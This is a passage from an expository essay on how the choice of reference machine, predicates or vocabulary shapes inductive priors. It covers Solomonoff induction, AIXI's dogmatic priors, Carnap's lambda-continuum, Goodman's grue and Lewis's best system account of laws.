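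One such machine, V, runs every program as U does but flips each output bit from the eleventh onwards. U's program for endless zeros therefore prints ten zeros and then endless ones on V, while U's program for ten zeros followed by endless ones prints only zeros. If these programs are 12 and 20 bits long, respectively, and we ignore all others, then after ten zeros U gives another zero a probability of 256/257, or 99.6%. On V the lengths are swapped, so the probability of another zero is 0.4%. When every program is included, V's probability for a one is still exactly U's probability for a zero.

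The translation prefix can be short because it only has to contain the instruction to flip the output from the eleventh bit onwards. Flipping twice restores the original, so the same prefix also translates in the other direction. The translation constant therefore gives no reason to call U natural and V contrived.

If the eleventh bit is a zero, V's user loses about 8 bits on that prediction, and the zero rules out the program that switches to ones. But someone can build a machine that starts flipping at any chosen position, so for data of any length there is a machine that reverses the next prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that, for a short string and any finite continuation, some machine predicts that continuation.

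Less obviously, the machine also affects how the probability that a pattern will break depends on the pattern's length. Rathmanner and Hutter show that after n ones in a row, the probability of a zero is roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. A zero is therefore more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because a million is easier to describe. Both probabilities are tiny, and Rathmanner and Hutter defend the difference as reasonable caution about simple numbers. But which numbers are simple depends on the machine, so changing the machine can change the points at which a zero is more probable.

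### Choosing a machine is choosing a prior

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, worked out exactly which priors can come from a universal machine. They compared Solomonoff's construction with the *universal mixture*, which Leonid Levin introduced later. A universal mixture starts from a list of every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, gives each of them a positive weight, and adds them up:

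M(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + w₃ν₃(x) + …

Here the semimeasures ν₁, ν₂ and so on serve as theories, and a program must also be able to approximate the weights from below. Wood and colleagues prove that every Solomonoff prior is a universal mixture and that every universal mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some machine.

To convert a machine into a mixture, we split each program into a codeword that names a theory and the remaining bits that run it. Each codeword of length n adds 2^(-n) to its theory's weight. To convert a mixture into a machine, we assign each theory codewords that match its weight. For example, a theory with a weight of 3/8 gets one two-bit codeword and one three-bit codeword, since 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. The new machine reads a codeword and runs the theory it names. It is universal because every theory has a codeword.

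Choosing a reference machine therefore means choosing prior weights. A prior that gives one favorite computable theory 99% of the probability and divides the remaining 1% among all the others is formally as valid as any other Solomonoff prior.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, rejects a popular argument for Occam's razor, which holds that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors favor continuations that make the data more compressible, and that they provably converge on the truth whenever a program could generate the data, at least approximately. But the proof works for any Bayesian mixture, however its weights are chosen. The total expected loss is at most −log₂ of the weight given to the true theory, so convergence only requires that weight to be above zero. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's predictors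 are characterized by the assumption that a program could generate the data, at least approximately. The argument therefore shows only that they are reliable if that assumption holds.

*A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (2015) weakens the connection with length further. Solomonoff's definition feeds the machine fair coin tosses, which is why a program's weight depends only on its length. The paper proves that a wide range of other random inputs produces exactly the same class of priors. With a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten, for example, ten 1s in a row have a probability of 35% and a single 0 only 10%, so a ten-bit program could outweigh a one-bit program. Any prior defined with this coin can also be defined using fair tosses and program lengths on some other machine.

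Some preference for simplicity remains, because short codewords are as scarce here as in any other description language, but the choice of machine determines which theories have them.

### Convergence in the long run

The usual reply is that data eventually removes the difference between the machines' predictions. Each of two Solomonoff priors is at least some fixed fraction of the other, so neither gives zero probability to anything that has positive probability under the other. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins then implies that, as data comes in, the largest disagreement between the rescaled priors about any future event shrinks to zero, with probability 1 under either prior.

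Convergence with probability 1 allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these priors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* constructs a counterexample to the claim that predictions converge to the true probabilities on every sequence that passes all effective tests of randomness. Neth regards such exceptions as normal for Bayesian convergence theorems and doesn't consider them an objection to Solomonoff's approach.

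The more serious problem is that the guarantee may take many observations to become useful. With a translation constant of 1,000 bits, the extra loss averages at most 1,000/n bits per observation after n observations. That limit is negligible after a million observations, but after a hundred it is 10 bits per observation, which is too high to offer any protection. It also matters whether people choose their machines before they see the data. If two people fix their machines and then collect data, their predictions converge. But Sterkenburg points out that when the data are already known, the ratio between their probabilities on two machines can be anything.

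### Starting with existing knowledge

To avoid waiting for more data, Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing knowledge y in front of a short string x and predicting the continuation of yx. In the extreme case, y could contain all of science. The combined string would then be so long that the choice of machine would have little effect on its predicted continuation.

They illustrate the value of a long history with a sequence that repeats one complicated image, whose complexity is about a million bits. The limit on total error also starts at about a million. After the image has appeared once, any reasonable program can copy it, so the limit on future errors becomes very small. Background knowledge y can offset a large translation constant in the same way, if the mistakes the machine would cause are about things y already covers.

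But a long y doesn't help much if someone chooses the machine knowing y, because the flipping machine can wait until y ends to start flipping. If y is a trillion bits long, the instruction to start there needs about 40 bits for the number, and perhaps a dozen more to mark where the number ends. The machine then agrees with U on all of y and makes the opposite prediction about the next observation.

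Even a machine chosen with no intent to favor a theory can cause problems when two theories fit y equally well, because the relative prior weights it assigns them then carry over in full to the new data. This is likely to happen at the edge of current knowledge, where scientists most need help. The reply works best for questions that existing knowledge has largely answered.

### Accepting the dependence

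In a late paper quoted by Sterkenburg, Solomonoff recalls that he long felt the dependence on a machine was "a serious flaw in the concept". He later came to see the choice of machine as a necessary way to put prior information into the system. For example, a biologist might use a machine with short instructions for common biological processes, and a physicist might choose another.

This fits Wood and colleagues' proof that choosing a machine is equivalent to choosing a set of prior weights. It also gives up the claim to have found a single prior that everyone should use. Neth observes that this won't bother subjective Bayesians, who hold that a prior expresses a person's own beliefs. But anyone who uses the prior to settle a dispute between two theories needs to justify their choice of machine, just as Norton asks people to justify their choice of language.

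Another option is to keep only the conclusions that hold on every machine. Müller turned to this approach after searching for a natural machine and proving that his method couldn't find one. He uses it in *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), a debate with the philosopher Kelvin McQueen about Müller's theory that reality consists fundamentally of observers' states, with no external world underneath. Solomonoff's formula gives the chance of moving from one state to the next, and the theory makes only predictions that don't depend on the choice of universal machine. For example, as a run of ones gets longer, the probability that the next digit is also a one approaches 1.

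The probabilities that two Solomonoff priors assign to the same sequence can differ by at most a fixed factor, however long the sequence is. Most pairs of priors have no such limit. For example, the probability of 1,000 heads in a row is about 400 million times higher for a coin that lands heads 51% of the time than for a fair coin, and this factor keeps growing with the run. With a translation constant of 1,000 bits in each direction, two Solomonoff priors never differ by more than a factor of 2^1,000. The two coins exceed that factor after about 35,000 heads.

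The drawback is that the theory makes no prediction about what follows ten zeros, since some machine supports each answer. McQueen and Müller say that the machine-independent predictions mainly concern long strings, but they give no exact length that counts as long enough. They compare this with perturbation theory, where physicists need some quantity to be small without defining "small" exactly. The comparison is fair for an observer whose state contains a vast amount of data, but it doesn't help a scientist with fifty measurements.

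### Putnam's argument and Neth's dilemma

No program can compute the Solomonoff prior, but Solomonoff held that it can still serve as a "gold standard" that practical methods approximate. Neth argues that this conflicts with the defense that predictions based on different reference machines converge as data accumulate, because the approximations need not converge with one another.

The argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. The construction starts with any prior p that a program can compute and builds a sequence D one bit at a time. Each new bit is the one to which p assigns the lower probability given the bits so far, or 0 if p assigns both a probability of one half.

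Since a program can compute p, a program can also compute D. p never gives the next bit of D a probability above one half, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2^(−n), which is a total loss of at least n bits, and it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. For example, if p treats every bit as a fair coin toss, then D is an endless string of zeros, and p still gives each new zero a probability of one half. The Solomonoff prior, which is uncomputable, has a total loss on D of at most the length of D's program.

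Neth's dilemma follows in four steps.

1. A usable approximation has to be a computable prior, so there is some computable sequence to which it gives zero probability.
2. A second approximation, based on another machine or another method of approximating, can give that sequence a positive probability.
3. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires the two priors to agree about which events have zero probability. These two don't agree, so the theorem no longer guarantees that they converge.
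4. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that in such a case the second prior must give a positive probability to *polarization*, in which the same evidence drives the two priors towards complete disagreement.

Two simple priors illustrate polarization. The first treats every bit as a fair coin toss. The second divides its probability equally between the fair coin and a machine that prints only zeros. After ten zeros, the second prior assigns a probability of 99.9% to the next thousand bits all being zeros. The first assigns this a probability of 2^(−1,000), no matter how many zeros have already appeared.

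Defenders of Solomonoff induction must therefore choose between guaranteed convergence and a usable prior. They could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same sequences, but that would exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to be able to learn every computable pattern.

The problem remains even if the approximation improves as more computing time becomes available. Sterkenburg notes that at each prediction someone has to decide when to stop calculating. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. An extra step of calculation also may not bring the prediction closer to the right value.

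Neth considers the objection that one's real probabilities are Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth replies that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is doubtful that anyone could have Solomonoff's probabilities.

The dilemma shows only that approximations may fail to converge. Putnam's sequence seems unlikely to arise in practice, since a sequence that defeats a sophisticated predictor takes at least as much calculation as the predictor itself. But practical approximations can also disagree forever about simple patterns. Rathmanner and Hutter describe *context tree weighting*, an efficient method that averages over many models, each of which predicts the next bit from the last few bits. It usually has a fixed maximum depth (the number of earlier bits it can use), although unlimited-depth versions exist.

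If a sequence repeats twenty zeros followed by a one, the method can learn with a depth of 20 that a one follows exactly twenty zeros. With a depth of 10, it can't distinguish ten zeros from twenty. The next bit after ten or more zeros is a one in 1 case out of 11, so the probability the shallower version assigns to a one there will settle at about 9%. It loses about 4.8 bits in each cycle of 21, so no translation constant limits its total loss.

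### When the predictor also acts

A predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted, so it can correct its mistakes, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes and may never find out that it was wrong about the others. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, first described in 2000, is an idealized agent built on Solomonoff's prior. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected future reward, using a universal prior to weigh all the environments that a program could simulate. It then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.

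Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, however foolish. They start with an ordinary universal prior and a computable policy, such as always doing nothing. They then add a "hell" environment, which behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The new prior, which they call *dogmatic*, gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. It is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight.

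Take ε = 0.01, so that the odds are 100 to 1 in favor of the hell environment.

1. While the agent does nothing, both parts of the prior make identical predictions. The log-likelihood ratio between them is zero, and the odds stay at 100 to 1 indefinitely.
2. A departure from the policy earns nothing if the hell environment is real. Otherwise it earns an average reward of at most 1. Its expected value is therefore at most 1/101, or 0.0099.
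3. Doing nothing earns whatever the ordinary prior predicts. As long as that is more than 0.01, the agent does nothing.

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.05 from doing nothing will therefore never try anything else, even if another action would earn 1 every time.

The dogmatic machine is also close to the ordinary one. According to Leike and Hutter, it needs a prefix of only about seven bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs a prefix that describes little more than the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so the prefix is short if the policy is simple. A rule that excluded machines with million-bit translation constants would not exclude this one. A seven-bit prefix adds at most seven bits to a predictor's loss, but it can make AIXI lose almost all of the available reward.

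AIXI's estimate of the reward from its own policy is still guaranteed to converge to the truth while it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it never takes may never do so. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, yet a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random. The threat of punishment for deviating fails if the agent cares only about its next reward, because a punishment that lasts forever is then no worse than one that lasts a single step.

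The choice of machine also affects how such agents are scored. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that any computable policy, even doing nothing, scores close to the maximum under some machine, and that an ordinary AIXI scores close to zero under another. They conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

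A forced learning phase could remedy this, with an operator overriding the agent's choices and making it try other actions. A single reward earned after departing from the policy rules out the hell environment, in which such a reward has zero probability. If the agent tried everything often enough, it would be in much the same position as a predictor, and differences between machines would fade with data.

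However, the prior can favor an environment that punishes only departures after the millionth step. A million steps of forced exploration would not rule out this environment, and the extra condition takes few bits to describe. Exploration can also do harm. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed to keep exploring. On average over time, its expected reward approaches the best available from its current position, whatever machine defines the prior. To achieve this, it has to take actions already known to be very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where every action earns almost nothing, because the best available reward there is also almost nothing.

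The guarantee returns more fully in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter note that in one class of such environments, a Bayesian agent that plans further and further ahead eventually acts optimally without forced exploration. If some mistakes are permanent, the right amount of exploration depends on how probable these traps are, which the agent has to get from its prior because it can't safely find out by trying.

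## Carnap's logical probability: how the choice of predicates changes the answer

Two decades before Solomonoff published his method, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for a prior that anyone could work out from logic alone. He outlined his system in *On Inductive Logic* (1945). In deductive logic, evidence e entails a hypothesis h if h is true in every possible case in which e is true. Carnap extended this to partial entailment. If h is true in three quarters of the cases in which e is true, e supports h to degree 3/4.

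Someone still has to decide what the cases are and how much weight each one gets. Carnap took the cases from a formal language with names for individuals and a list of primitive predicates, such as "green" or "round". This list has the same role as the reference machine in Solomonoff induction, and changing it can change the probabilities.

### Weighing possible worlds

A *state description* lists, for every individual, which primitive predicates it has and which it lacks. With three individuals a, b and c and one predicate F, there are eight state descriptions. A measure m gives each of them a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. The degree to which e supports h is then

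c(h, e) = m(h and e) / m(e)

The measure *m-dagger* gives every state description the same weight. Carnap preferred *m-star*, which first groups state descriptions that differ only in which individuals have which properties. Each group is called a *structure description*. If the only predicate is F, the state descriptions in a group all have the same number of Fs. M-star gives every structure description the same weight and divides that weight equally among the state descriptions in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* works through the case of three individuals, where N stands for "not F".

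| Number of Fs | State descriptions | Weight of each, m-dagger | Weight of each, m-star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | FFF | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | FFN, FNF, NFF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | FNN, NFN, NNF | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Before any evidence, both measures assign probability 1/2 to c being F. Suppose that a turns out to be F. Under m-dagger, the four state descriptions in which a is F have a total weight of 1/2, and the two in which c is also F have a total weight of 1/4, so the probability that c is F is still 1/2. It stays at 1/2 if b is F too (1/8 divided by 1/4). Under m-star, the probability rises to 2/3 after the first F (1/3 divided by 1/2) and to 3/4 after the second (1/4 divided by 1/3).

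Carnap pointed out that with m-dagger, even a hundred Fs in a row would leave the probability that the next individual is F at 1/2. He rejected m-dagger because nobody who used it could learn from experience.

M-star allows learning because it is a simplicity prior over possible worlds. With a hundred individuals, the world in which everything is F has a weight of 1/101, which corresponds to a description of 6.7 bits. A world with fifty Fs in a particular arrangement corresponds to 103 bits. Under m-dagger, both worlds take 100 bits. Carnap did not think the equal weights for structure descriptions were self-evident. He wrote that only the consequences of m-star could justify choosing it.

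### Adding an irrelevant predicate

With two predicates, F and G, an individual can be both, F only, G only, or neither. These four combinations are the *cells* of the language. With p predicates there are k = 2^p cells. The *width* w of a property M is the number of cells that make it up, so F has a width of 2 in this language, and "F and G" has a width of 1. If s_M out of s observed individuals are M, m-star gives the next one a probability of

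(s_M + w) / (s + k)

of being M. Before any observations this equals w/k, and as the observations accumulate it approaches the observed frequency. The rule works as if the observer had already seen k imaginary individuals, one in each cell.

Carnap introduced width to repair Laplace's older rule, which uses (s_M + 1)/(s + 2) for every property. Laplace's rule leads to contradictions because it gives F and "F and G and H" the same initial probability, 1/2. With three predicates, Carnap's rule gives F a probability of 1/2 and "F and G and H" a probability of 1/8. But a property's width depends on which other predicates are on the list.

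If the first two individuals are both F, and F is the only predicate, the next individual is F with probability (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3/4. Adding an unrelated predicate, such as "was first seen on a Tuesday", lowers that probability to 2/3, even though we have learned nothing new about the individuals. The two predicates create four cells, two of which are F, so the probability becomes (2 + 2)/(2 + 4).

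| Predicates | Cells (k) | Width of F (w) | Probability of F after two Fs | Fs in a row needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3/4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2/3 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3/5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 0.501 | 4,096 |

Each added predicate doubles the number of imaginary individuals. Half of them are F however many there are, so the initial probability of F stays at 1/2, but it takes twice as much real evidence to move it by the same amount.

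More data removes this shift from the predictions, since all four languages eventually give the next F a probability close to 1. But the difference in total log loss grows without limit, though ever more slowly. Over a run of 1,000 Fs, someone with two predicates on the list loses 7.4 bits more than someone with one, and over a million Fs the extra loss is 17.3 bits. For two Solomonoff priors, the translation constants bound this difference.

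Adding an irrelevant predicate lowers the probability of a general law more than that of the next instance. Suppose a population has a million members and the first 1,000 are all F. In the one-predicate language, the law that everything is F has a probability of about one in a thousand. With one irrelevant predicate added, "not F" covers two cells, and the law requires both to be empty. Its probability drops to about one in a million, a shift of about 10 bits. In an infinite population, the law's probability is zero in every one of these languages, however many Fs anyone has seen. Carnap replied that an engineer who calls a law reliable is only betting that the next bridge won't be an exception, so the probability of the next instance is what matters. But that probability, which is the one in the table, also depends on the list of predicates, though data can correct it.

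Carnap accepted that the degree of confirmation depends on the language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought this fatal for a theory of scientific reasoning, because science keeps adding and dropping predicates, and each change would alter the support for unrelated hypotheses. Fine's *Logical (Conditional) Probability* (1973) compares the problem to the arbitrary choice of machine in measuring complexity.

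### Goodman's marbles and emeralds

Nelson Goodman's *A Query on Confirmation* (1946) raised a harder problem, which doesn't depend on the number of predicates. Suppose someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of the 99 days up to and including VE day in May 1945, and every marble is red. The next one will presumably be red too. Now let S mean "drawn by VE day and red, or drawn later and not red". All 99 marbles are also S. If the draws support predictions about S in the same way that they support predictions about red, then the next marble will probably be S, and therefore not red.

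Under m-star, after 99 red marbles, someone whose only predicate is "red" gives the next marble a probability of 100/101 of being red, while someone whose only predicate is S gives it 1/101. Both gave 1/2 before the first draw, and their log-odds now differ by 13.3 bits. If the marbles drawn after VE day keep coming up red, the user of S will eventually expect red too, but it takes 99 more red marbles to get back to even odds.

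Carnap and others required primitive predicates to be logically independent of one another, so "red" and S can't both be primitive in the same language. Goodman replied that this doesn't help, because a language with S alone is just as admissible as one with "red" alone. Width doesn't help either, since all primitive predicates have the same width.

Goodman later gave the puzzle its famous form with emeralds and the word "grue". In a simplified version, something is grue if it is examined and green, or unexamined and not green. In this example, the language has the predicates "green" and "examined", and two emeralds have been examined and both were green.

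| | Green | Not green |
|---|---|---|
| Examined | grue (2 observed) | not grue (0 observed) |
| Unexamined | not grue (0 observed) | grue (0 observed) |

Carnap gives a version of the rule for cases where something is already known about the next individual. It uses only the part of the sample that shares the known property. If the next emerald is known to be unexamined, that part is empty, because every emerald in the sample has been examined. "Unexamined" covers two cells, and "unexamined and green" is one of them, so the probability that the emerald is green is (0 + 1)/(0 + 2), or 1/2. An unexamined emerald is grue exactly when it isn't green, so the probability that it is grue is also 1/2. Both probabilities stay the same however many green emeralds have been examined.

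This is because m-star treats all cells alike. A language with the predicates "grue" and "examined" has the same four cells under different names. Swapping the two cells for unexamined objects turns green into grue without changing the evidence or m-star's weights, so m-star doesn't make either predicate more likely to apply to unexamined objects. In the one-predicate languages, evidence does affect predictions, but only because someone has already chosen between green and grue.

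The choice of individuals also affects the answer. In another of Goodman's examples, which he credits to Carl Hempel, a machine tosses up a ball every minute, and every third ball is red. If each toss is an individual and "red" is the only predicate, then after 96 tosses m-star gives a probability of about 15% that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If each block of three tosses is an individual and the only predicate is "non-red, non-red, then red", the probability is 33/34, or about 97%. Larger blocks do not always give better predictions. Goodman points out that even if the 96 tosses had no pattern, someone could describe them as one individual and take it as evidence that the next 96 would repeat the sequence.

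### A complete list of primitive predicates

Carnap first responded to the dependence on predicates by requiring a complete list, able to express every qualitative property in the universe. A complete list can't grow, so nobody could change the probabilities by adding to it. But nobody has such a list, and using one with m-star would make learning almost impossible. Thirty predicates define more than a billion cells, so the probability of another F would reach 90% only after about 4.3 billion Fs in a row. A complete list also wouldn't settle the choice between green and grue, because each can be defined in terms of the other using "examined".

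Carnap therefore also restricted the kind of predicate allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, in his last work he distinguished purely descriptive primitives, such as "green" and "blue", from those that mix a description with a location in time or space, such as "grue". Goodman had anticipated this defense in 1946 with a version in which S means "red and not marble number 100, or not red and marble number 100", where the number only identifies the marble and implies no order. This version avoids times and places but still refers to a particular object, and someone could ban that too. The same encyclopedia's *Projectibility* objects that such bans are too broad, because "occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" refers to a time but can appear in good hypotheses in cosmology.

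### The lambda-continuum

Carnap solved the added-predicate problem more successfully by changing the rule. In 1952 he published a whole range of rules, the *lambda-continuum*, governed by a positive number λ. In terms of cells, the probability that the next individual is M becomes

(s_M + λw/k) / (s + λ)

The rule now adds λ imaginary individuals instead of k. As λ grows, the rule approaches m-dagger, and as λ shrinks, it approaches the observed frequency. M-star is the case where λ equals k, the number of cells, so its λ doubles with each added predicate. If λ stays fixed at 2, the probability of another F after two Fs is 3/4 whether the language has one predicate, two, or ten, because F always covers half the cells (w/k = 1/2).

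Logicians now study this property under the name *language invariance*. In *Predicate Exchangeability and Language Invariance in Pure Inductive Logic*, Kließ and Paris (2013) call a probability function language invariant if it belongs to a family with one function for every finite list of predicates, where the functions for longer and shorter lists agree on every sentence they share. They also require that swapping the names of predicates leave the probabilities unchanged. Without this second requirement, the basic probability functions from which they build the others would meet the condition trivially, since each could be extended to larger languages in arbitrary ways. M-star's own values in the different languages fail the requirement, as the change from 3/4 to 2/3 shows, but the rule with fixed λ meets it.

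Someone still has to choose λ. After two Fs, the probability of a third is 83% with a λ of 1, 58% with a λ of 10, and 50.1% with a λ of 1,000. This spread is as wide as the one from adding predicates. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which people replace when they find one that works better. He later preferred to base the choice on principle, but he never identified a single correct value.

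Even with λ fixed, the probability also depends on how finely the predicates divide the possibilities. Carnap's later systems allow *families* of predicates, such as colors, where exactly one predicate in the family applies to each individual. Before any observations, the rule gives every predicate in a family equal probability. With λ = 2, after two green emeralds, the probability that the next one is green is 3/4 if the family is "green" and "not green", but 2/3 if it is "green", "blue" and "some other color".

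In the emerald problem, with "green" and "examined" as the predicates, the two cells for unexamined emeralds have equal shares of the imaginary individuals and no real ones. So the probability that an unexamined emerald is green is 1/2 for every value of λ.

### Attribute spaces and analogy

In work published after his death in 1970, Carnap used the geometry of attributes to help set their probabilities. Colors, for example, form a space in which some shades lie closer together than others. One set of parameters measures how much of the space each predicate covers, and these measures replace the equal initial shares. If green covers a fifth of the color space, its initial probability is 1/5, however finely someone divides the rest. Another set measures how similar two attributes are, so observing one can raise the probability of others near it.

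The geometry adds information that a list of predicates leaves out, and it can explain why splitting "not green" into several colors shouldn't matter. But someone has to choose the geometry, and a person who thought of grue as a single quality could choose a space in which examined green things and unexamined blue things lie next to each other.

Similarity is also hard to combine with Carnap's rules. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, traces the difficulty to the lambda-continuum's assumption that the probability of an outcome depends only on how often it has occurred and on the total number of observations. Under this assumption, seeing ten blue objects can't make a blue-green one more likely than a red one.

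Brian Skyrms dropped the assumption and averaged several Carnapian rules with different starting weights. On a wheel of fortune, a run of results in one sector can then raise the probability of the sectors next to it. This influence fades as observations accumulate, because Skyrms kept Carnap's requirement that the order of the observations not matter. Domenico Costantini, Theo Kuipers and Ilkka Niiniluoto dropped both the assumption and the requirement, and in their systems the influence lasts. Huttegger finds these systems somewhat ad hoc, because nobody has shown what assumptions about the world would lead to them.

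Patrick Maher developed another of Carnap's ideas into a system that averages over two hypotheses about a pair of predicates. Under the first, the predicates may be related in any way, and Carnap's rule applies to the four cells. Under the second, they are statistically independent, and the rule applies to each predicate separately. If being green is independent of being examined, examined emeralds are evidence about unexamined ones.

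In this example, the two hypotheses start with equal weight, and m-star's settings apply throughout. After two examined green emeralds, the first hypothesis still gives an unexamined emerald a 1/2 probability of being green, while the second gives it 3/4. The evidence favors the first by 6 to 5, so the weighted average of these probabilities is 61%. After a hundred examined green emeralds, the average rises to 94%.

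So Maher's system does learn that emeralds are green. But if "grue" and "examined" are the primitive predicates, the same calculation gives a 94% probability that an unexamined emerald is grue. The independence hypothesis means something different in each language, because if color is independent of examination, grueness generally isn't. M-star with both predicates favored neither "green" nor "grue", but it learned nothing about unexamined emeralds. Maher's system does learn about them, but what it learns depends on which predicates are primitive.

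### Entrenchment, natural kinds and judgment

Goodman's own answer, from 1955, relied on how often people have used a predicate in past predictions. They have often used "green" and other words for the same class of things, but hardly ever "grue". Goodman called this record of use *entrenchment* and held that when two predictions conflict, we should reject the one whose predicate is much less entrenched.

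This gives the right answer for emeralds, and it uses information that Carnap's formal rules left out. It is less useful for constructing a prior, because it ranks predicates without specifying how many bits a better record is worth. It also describes a habit without explaining why the habit should succeed. Goodman didn't think it needed to, since he saw the task as describing which inductions people accept as valid.

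Chris Dorst (2014), in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, argues that entrenchment fails even at that task, because it is no easier to establish which predicates are entrenched than which classes matter to nature. Everything people have called "green" so far was also grue, so their past usage fits the hypothesis that they meant grue all along, and counting past uses of the word doesn't reveal which class they were projecting. Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory*, also concludes that the theory doesn't solve the problem.

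Other philosophers appeal to nature instead of usage. They argue that green things resemble one another in a way that grue things don't, so "green" picks out something closer to a *natural kind*. David Lewis developed this idea into a theory of natural properties. If they are right, we have a reason to expect predictions about green to succeed. But scientists find out which kinds are natural largely by induction, and they need predicates to begin. Carnap came to treat the choice of a language as a problem that those who apply inductive logic must settle outside the formal system.

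The statistician Bruno de Finetti gave up looking for a choice that everyone must accept on logical grounds. Huttegger explains that for de Finetti, treating a set of observations as alike is a personal judgment, which requires some knowledge of the situation. In his early work, Carnap had held that rationality requires anyone without such knowledge to treat the observations as alike. De Finetti asked only that people's predictions fit their own judgments.

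His example of two similar but not identical coins also applies to the emeralds. The examined stones are flips of one coin and the unexamined stones are flips of the other, with heads meaning green. Every possible chance of heads for the first coin starts out equally likely. After two examined emeralds turn out green, someone who judges that the coins have the same chance of heads will give an unexamined emerald a 3/4 probability of being green. Someone who judges the chances to be unrelated, and also starts with every chance equally likely for the second coin, will say 1/2. Someone who judges them to be opposite, so that one coin's chance of heads is the other's chance of tails, will say 1/4, which is the grue prediction. All three positions are consistent, and until someone examines more emeralds, only background knowledge can decide between them.

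## Theories and concepts written in formal logic

In Carnap's system, the choice of predicates changed how much weight each possible world received. It can also change the number of symbols needed to write a theory. David Lewis, while trying to explain what makes a truth a law of nature, showed that any theory can be written as one short sentence if the language has a suitable predicate.

### Everything is F

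In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) defends the *best system account* of laws, which goes back to John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey. He compares all the true theories of the world, each organized as a set of axioms plus everything that follows from them. Some have few axioms but contain little information, while others contain more information but need more axioms. The best system has the best balance of simplicity and information, and the laws of nature are the regularities that belong to it. The fact that every coin in a certain jar is a penny would normally not be a law, because an axiom about the jar would add length but hardly any information.

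Simplicity depends on vocabulary, though, and Lewis gives a recipe for making any theory simple.

1. Take any theory S.
2. Define a predicate F that applies to everything in the worlds where S is true, and to nothing in any other world.
3. Treat F as a primitive, so that it needs no definition.
4. Replace all the axioms of S with the single axiom "everything is F".

The new axiom is true in exactly the same worlds as S, so it rules out just as much. Since a system can now include more truths without becoming less simple, the best system might as well contain every truth about the world. Every regularity would then be a law, including the one about the pennies.

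Suppose listing every fact about a small world takes a billion bits. A set of laws takes 2,000 bits and, by predicting many of the facts, cuts the list of remaining facts to 400 million bits. By the standard of two-part MDL, the laws are far better than the bare list. But if the predicate F applies only to things in that exact world, "everything is F" might take ten bits and leave nothing to list.

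The predicate F shortens the description by moving its length into the language, as the one-bit codeword does on machine W. A scientist who built F from a false theory would discover the error when a prediction failed. But data can't solve Lewis's problem, because the best system account compares only theories that are true of the world's entire history, so no observation could rule any of them out.

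### Natural properties

Lewis's remedy is to restrict the primitives. Most ways of grouping things are arbitrary, but Lewis held that a few properties, which he called *perfectly natural*, mark real similarities. Physics tries to discover them, and the "colors" of quarks may be an example. A candidate for the best system can use only predicates that stand for perfectly natural properties. F presumably doesn't qualify, so anyone who wants to state S has to write out its axioms. Lewis concedes it is still hard to say what makes a formulation simple, but he thinks the problem is no longer insoluble.

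Wheeler (2016), in *Simplicity, Language-Dependency and the Best System Account of Laws*, recounts an objection from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose scientists have found the best system that uses only natural predicates. A newcomer then proposes a simpler, more informative theory whose predicates don't stand for natural properties. Scientists would welcome the new theory, yet on Lewis's account they would be giving up the true laws. They would have no way of noticing, since both theories are true and no experiment detects naturalness.

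Lewis has a partial answer, because he thinks physicists discover laws and natural properties together. They have reason to believe in quark colors if they can't find a satisfactory system of laws without them. So the success of the newcomer's theory would be evidence that its predicates are natural. But in van Fraassen's case, that evidence is misleading. Lewis could rule the case out by defining natural properties as those in the most successful theory. He would then need another way to exclude F, because the theory written with F is the most successful of all if success means being short and informative.

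### Laws relative to a vocabulary

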